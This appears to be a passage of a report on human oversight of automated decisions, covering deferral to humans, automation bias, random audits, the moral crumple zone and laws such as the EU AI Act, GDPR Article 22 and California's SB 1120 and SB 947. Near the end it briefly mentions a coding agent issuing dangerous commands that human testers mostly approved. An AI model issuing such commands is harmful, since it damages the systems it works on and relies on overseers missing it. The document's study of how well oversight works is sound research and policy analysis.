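Dividing cases can also make unfairness worse. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag had a classifier and a simulated moderator look for hate speech and offensive language in tweets. The classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The moderator was equally accurate on both groups. When the simpler method divided the tweets between them, the gap grew to 45 points, and Mozannar and Sontag's own method didn't reduce it significantly. The result depends on which tweets go to the classifier and which go to the moderator, so an institution has to test the whole arrangement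 for fairness even if it has tested each part.

### Where selective automation fails

The rule relies on the system's confidence scores, which can become inaccurate when new cases differ from the old ones. The system will keep deciding statements scored 0.95 even if only 80% of them are now true, and nobody will see the mistakes because people get only the uncertain cases.

A system's confidence also reflects only the information it has. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives the example of an AI that sees a chest X-ray while the doctor also has the patient's medical records. The AI may be right to assign a diagnosis a high probability based on the image and still be wrong about the patient. A person might notice the decisive fact, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, but only if they see the case.

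Maximizing the number of correct answers is the wrong goal when some errors are much worse than others. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 5% probability of disease. If the machine clears them all, it makes 50 mistakes and is 95% accurate. A doctor who finds 40 of the 50 sick patients but wrongly refers 95 healthy ones makes 105 mistakes. Under the accuracy rule, the machine would decide these cases. But if a missed disease is 20 times as bad as a needless referral, the machine's mistakes count as 1,000 and the doctor's as 295. Referring everyone would count as 950. An institution can use the same method to minimize harm instead of errors, but someone must first decide how much worse a missed disease is than a needless referral.

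Many decisions have more than two options. With five possible treatments, the system must give a probability for each, and researchers must measure how people respond to every combination of probabilities. This is possible in principle but needs far more data than a yes-or-no decision. If patients want different things from treatment, no single answer counts as correct, so *V*(*x*) can't be measured.

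People may also judge differently when they receive only the cases the machine passes on. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) tested 226 participants by imitating a system that passes on too many cases of one kind, and concludes that this skewed mix can change people's accuracy and make the person and machine perform worse together. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with a system that withheld its less reliable predictions. This undid part of the harm from inaccurate predictions, but clinicians missed more cases that needed attention when they knew the system had withheld a prediction, perhaps because they found that reassuring.

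Changing the mix of cases people see doesn't always lower their accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues considered a design in which the AI automatically accepts statements with *x* above 0.58 and people judge the rest without seeing *x*. People's accuracy would be about 61% if they kept judging as they had judged the full set, and about 65% if they adjusted for the larger share of false statements among those that remain. So people should at least know what kind of cases they are getting.

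Hard cases are also tiring. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 is typical. The paper proposes a system that factors in how much work a person has already done when deciding whether to give them another case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with experts who have limited time. Its system learns how accurate a language model is at each level of stated confidence, but it gets feedback late and only on the cases it sends to people.

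### Other ways to arrange a review

Having people record their own opinion before they see the machine's output guards against anchoring. It also lets a formula combine the two, instead of leaving people to do so themselves.

The fact-checking data suggest that the gain would be small where automation is possible. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula that combined the AI's probability with the probabilities people reported. It was right 75.3% of the time, about the same as the best mixed design. But the formula was about two percentage points better than people who saw *x* and decided every case themselves, so it could be useful where every case needs a human opinion. The people whose probabilities it used had already seen *x*, so this wasn't a direct test of having people answer before they see it. People who know their opinion will go into a formula may also exaggerate it to get their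 way.

Exaggerating the machine's confidence is a more tempting way to make people listen. For example, a designer might report 100% whenever *x* is at least 0.75. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people believed the numbers. Once people learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted without exaggeration.

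Second readers cost more, but they can also find mistakes in cases where the machine is confident. In an invented example, a person is right on 85% of cases and a machine on 90%, they judge separately, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 22% of cases and are both wrong on only 1.5%. If another person settles the disagreements and gets 80% of them right, overall accuracy is about 94%. If the first person and the machine tend to make the same mistakes, and are both wrong on 5% of cases, overall accuracy falls to 92%. The arrangement works only if the first person doesn't see the machine's answer, as in the British breast-screening design where software replaces the second reader.

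Random audits are cheaper. A clinic whose software decides 10,000 cases a month could have experts recheck 200 of them, chosen at random, without showing them the software's answer. If the software is right 98% of the time, as its maker claims, they should find about four errors. If the clinic investigated whenever they found nine or more, it would have a false alarm in about 2% of months. If accuracy had slipped to 94%, each monthly audit would have about an 85% chance of catching the drop.

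An audit will miss most of the software's mistakes, since it covers only 2% of the cases. But it gives the clinic information that selective automation would otherwise hide, which the clinic can use to recalibrate *x* or to stop automating some kinds of case. Mixing the audited cases in with the uncertain ones also means that the clinic's experts continue to see ordinary patients.

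## Who should have the final say, and who answers for it?

Selective automation assigns each case to a person or the AI, whichever is more likely to decide it correctly. But some reasons for having a person decide don't depend on error rates. Somebody must answer for the decision, the person affected may want reasons and a hearing, some choices depend on values, and some cases may call for mercy. Most of these reasons require a responsible institution and an effective appeals process, rather than a person deciding every case. Lawmakers often require a person anyway, and rarely ask for evidence that this helps.

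### Does each reason need a person in every case?

Answering for a decision means explaining it, correcting it if it was wrong, and accepting a penalty if it was careless. An Arizona lawmaker argued on these grounds for a state law that requires physicians to review insurance denials. Fox News quotes the lawmaker as saying that such a decision must come from a licensed physician, "not an anonymous program".

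But an institution can also explain a decision, correct it and pay compensation. The maker of the eye-screening program IDx-DR already accepts liability for its readings. An institution is harder to punish than a person, though. A large insurer may treat a fine as a cost of business, while a doctor who signs careless denials can lose their licence. That is a reason to make a named person answerable for the system, but that person doesn't have to decide each case. An airline captain answers for the whole flight, including the hours when the autopilot steers.

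People want a hearing partly for accuracy, since a patient may know something that isn't in the file, and partly for respect. Someone who loses a job or a benefit may want to put their side to a person who can change the decision, even if that person upholds it. An appeal can provide this, as long as people use it. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of refused requests for care in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public insurance for older people. Insurers wholly or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals that were appealed.

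Out of 1,000 refusals, that makes roughly 120 appeals and 98 reversals. The 880 patients who didn't appeal probably had weaker cases on average, but if even a quarter of them deserved a reversal, 220 went without care they should have had, more than twice as many as the appeals helped. An appeal also comes too late for someone who has already spent three weeks in jail. So a hearing before the decision takes effect is worth requiring where the harm is immediate and irreversible. Elsewhere an appeal may be enough, if it is easy to make and somebody also checks the refusals that nobody appeals.

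Values seem to be the best reason for a human decision, since data can't show how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a new crime, but judges don't have to weigh the two separately in every case. A legislature can set that weight once, in public, and a system can then apply it to everyone. If sixty judges decide instead, each may use a different weight without telling anybody. In medical treatment, a person does have to choose between a longer life and a better one in every case, but that person is the patient, so this isn't an argument for letting the doctor overrule the software.

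Mercy means sparing someone even though the rule applies to them and the facts are right. Lawmakers can't list all the occasions for it in advance, because anything they listed would become part of the rule. So someone needs the power to override the system's decision. That power could be limited to leniency, so that a judge could release a defendant the algorithm would detain but not detain one it would release. It could also be limited to cases where someone asks for it, as with a pardon.

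Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most of the bail judges they studied became less accurate by overruling the algorithm, often to release someone it recommended detaining. Some of those releases may have been acts of mercy, and others bad predictions. If judges had to record whether they overruled the algorithm out of mercy or because they predicted a different outcome, a court could check their predictions against what happened, and the public could debate whether the mercy was justified.

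### The cost of a signature

The case against requiring a human decision starts from the people it harms. Suppose a screening programme photographs 100,000 people, of whom 5,000 have a disease that needs treatment. The software alone misses 250 of them. The law then requires a grader to approve every result, and because the grader sometimes wrongly overrules the software, the programme misses 350. If one in twenty of those extra 100 patients goes blind, the signature has cost five people their sight. (All these figures are invented.)

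Those five patients are easy to overlook, because harm from a machine acting alone makes the news, while harm from a grader's override looks like ordinary bad luck. But nobody would approve a treatment that blinded five more people than the alternative just because it seemed more humane. Anyone who wants the requirement should therefore explain what good it does, and why an appeal and a named official couldn't do the same good with less harm. In courts, a less accurate procedure reduces liberty as well as safety, because it keeps some people in jail needlessly.

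The argument is sound where its premise is true, but that depends on the particular system and the people using it. In Dane County, the algorithm's recommendations were not clearly better than the judge's decisions, however the errors were weighted. The premise may also become true later. In Agarwal and colleagues' estimates, having people decide every case helped slightly with GPT-4o but did harm with GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule requiring this could save lives when lawmakers pass it but lead to deaths a few years later, so such rules should have a review date.

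A better objection is that whoever chooses the software may benefit from skewing its decisions. An insurer saves money when it refuses care, and it can set its system to refuse more. The system's "accuracy" then means agreement with the insurer's own criteria. Requiring a qualified doctor to spend substantial time on each refusal makes mass refusals expensive, which protects patients even if the doctor judges individual cases no better than the software. The argument doesn't apply to a public eye-screening programme, which gains nothing from missing a disease.

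The requirement can also apply only to decisions that go against the patient. Iowa lets software do the first review of a request for care but does not let it be the sole basis for refusing, delaying or downgrading the request, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). If the software approves most requests by itself, patients get answers sooner, and mistaken approvals mainly cost the insurer money.

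### What do people prefer?

In surveys, many people say they want a human to decide. The Pew Research Center polled about 11,000 American adults in December 2022, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. On hiring, 71% opposed letting AI make the final decision and 7% favoured it.

Fear of mistakes doesn't fully explain the discomfort. In the same Pew survey, 40% thought AI would reduce mistakes in health care and 27% thought it would increase them. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment by either a doctor or a computer, which they described as equally accurate. 40% signed up when a doctor would do it, compared with 26% when a computer would. People seemed to worry that a computer would overlook what was unusual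 about them. The resistance disappeared when the computer only advised a doctor who made the decision.

These results are from before most people had used a chatbot, and attitudes may have changed since. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) reports a poll in which 27% of American adults had used AI for questions about physical health. But looking up a symptom is very different from accepting a machine's diagnosis, so the poll doesn't show whom they would want to decide.

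Patients' preference for a human is a good reason to offer one, but a weaker reason to impose one on everybody, since some patients would rather have the more accurate reading. A clinic could tell patients the error rates of the human and the AI and let them choose. That wouldn't work for bail, where the defendant and a possible victim may want different things, or for insurance, where the patient would choose whichever reviewer refuses fewer claims.

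### What the law requires

| Law | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | No seriously harmful or legally binding decision by software alone, with exceptions | In force; the Commission has proposed changes |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Software may decide alone in most cases, with safeguards | In force since February 2026 |
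| California SB 1120 | Only a qualified clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary | In force since January 2025 |
| California SB 947 | No dismissal or discipline based on software alone | Applies from July 2027 |

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, though awareness may not help much. The Straits Times reports that many people trust machines even after being warned not to, and mentions students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency.

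Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop may satisfy it. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can do great harm.

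The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person still has the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the decision. This is the appeal model, in which a human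 steps in only if the person asks.

The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because a company could have an employee sign off on the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA assessed her negatively. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman couldn't have got an explanation from either company, since the lender didn't know how the score was produced and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

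The ruling concerned a score that one company passes to another, but its reasoning could also apply to a firm whose own staff approve nearly everything the software recommends. Europe's data protection authorities already say in their guidance that token human involvement isn't enough.

The European Commission has proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, describes the changes as refinements. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In another paper, EDRi warns that automated decisions could become the default for jobs, credit and services, with human intervention "reduced to a formal step". The rewrite was still a proposal in March 2026. A separate law that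 postponed Article 14 is already in force.

Britain has gone further in the same direction. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, software may make most significant decisions by itself. The organisation must tell people about such a decision and let them respond to it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a human signature alone shouldn't change its legal status. The British rules fit fairly well with the reasons for having humans decide, but their value depends on whether people who receive a bad decision know their rights and have the energy to use them.

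### Insurance and dismissal in the United States

American states have mostly chosen to require a person to make each decision to refuse care. California led with SB 1120 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 1120*, 2024). Under the law, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must decide what is medically necessary, after considering the patient's history, circumstances and own doctor's recommendation. The insurer must explain a refusal in writing, tell the patient how to complain, and give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

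Seven more states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, according to RISE Health. The laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama took effect between June and October. Those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah follow in January 2027, and the one in Illinois in January 2028. Most forbid denying coverage based on AI alone. Texas had gone further in 2025, when it barred insurers from using automated systems to make adverse decisions, even in part, according to the American Medical Association.

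Some of the new laws also let regulators examine the total number of refusals. Insurers in Washington must report how many refusals were made with AI's help, and Maryland's commissioner can investigate if refusals rise sharply. Such figures could reveal that a system refuses too often, even when every refusal carries a doctor's name.

Some of these laws may not last. A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome, according to Mondaq's *The State Of AI Regulation In Healthcare* (2026).

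On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, which applies the same idea to the workplace. As National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* describes the law, an employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on software, a human must corroborate the result from the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer can't use a result that the reviewer finds inaccurate or misleading. The employer must also give the employee a notice saying that software was the main basis for the decision and whom to contact.

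The law doesn't define "primarily", and the penalty is only $500 per violation. Asking someone to corroborate a result also invites them to look for evidence in its favour. A better safeguard would be to require reviewers to write down what the file supports before they see the software's recommendation. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

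### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the company or the technology. The Straits Times quotes her warning that the human "may become simply a component" that bears the moral and legal responsibility.

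In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly. The accident investigators also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that automation tends to produce.

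When someone sues over a harmful AI recommendation in medicine, the software's maker may argue that the real cause of the harm was the clinician's failure to override it. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes a California bill, AB 2575, that would have barred makers and hospitals from using this argument. The bill would also have protected staff from retaliation for following or rejecting the software's advice. Governor Newsom vetoed it. He praised its aims but considered one of its standards of proof impractical, and he thought the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge retaliation complaints.

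He did sign AB 1979, which from January 2027 requires clinics and physicians to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgement whenever AI informs a patient's care. Pitts and Hennessy (2026) conclude in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, will answer for AI used at the bedside. That is better than leaving the blame with the doctor on duty. But a developer can still blame a doctor who didn't override the AI, and the law gives that doctor no extra time to check it.

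### Does a required reviewer excuse a bad system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials be free to override it, and others require meaningful human involvement. He found that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms, which the evidence mostly contradicts. Such policies, he writes in a passage quoted by Wilson and colleagues, "create a loophole" for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. For example, an agency can add a human reviewer and keep a bad risk score that it might otherwise have had to abandon.

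Wilson and colleagues cite the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, as an example of how law can encourage this kind of "humanwashing". The proposal left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim a human in the loop without saying what the human did. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who sees the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the person has and whether there is evidence for it.

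In 2023, before the recent laws, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after software picked them out, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so SB 1120 should rule out such reviews for the decisions it covers, but it sets no minimum time. The reviewer may also be unqualified to judge the case. In an American Medical Association survey reported in Common Dreams' *Advocates Call for End of Deadly Tactic Used by For-Profit Health Insurers*, only 16% of physicians who had discussed a case with an insurer's reviewing "peer" said that the peer was often or always qualified.

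Defenders of oversight can reply that these are failures of badly designed jobs. People given two seconds, no training and a quota will miss errors however capable they are. Faas and colleagues treat oversight as work that employers have to design. The experts in their workshops wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, to understand what the AI was good and bad at, to contribute something of their own, and to talk to other reviewers. Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into advice for designers, but didn't test whether following it helps reviewers catch more errors.

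The defenders have some better evidence. The child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania, who had experience and the authority to disagree, coped fairly well with wrong scores. But the bail judges had both too, and most of them made outcomes worse. So training, time and authority may make review effective in some jobs, and an institution can't assume that they will in its own case.

Under Green's proposal, before an agency adopted an algorithm, it would have to show, with evidence, that using one is appropriate for the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Planting errors would provide much of the evidence at modest cost. On current results, the Pennsylvania screeners might pass, but the testers who approved most of a coding agent's dangerous commands would fail.

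The proposal's weakness is that it requires proof only for decisions made with an algorithm. Bail judges didn't have to show that their unaided predictions were accurate before they began jailing people. If an agency can't prove that its oversight works and goes back to purely human decisions, the people affected may be worse off. Agencies should have to test purely human decisions in the same way and publish both results.
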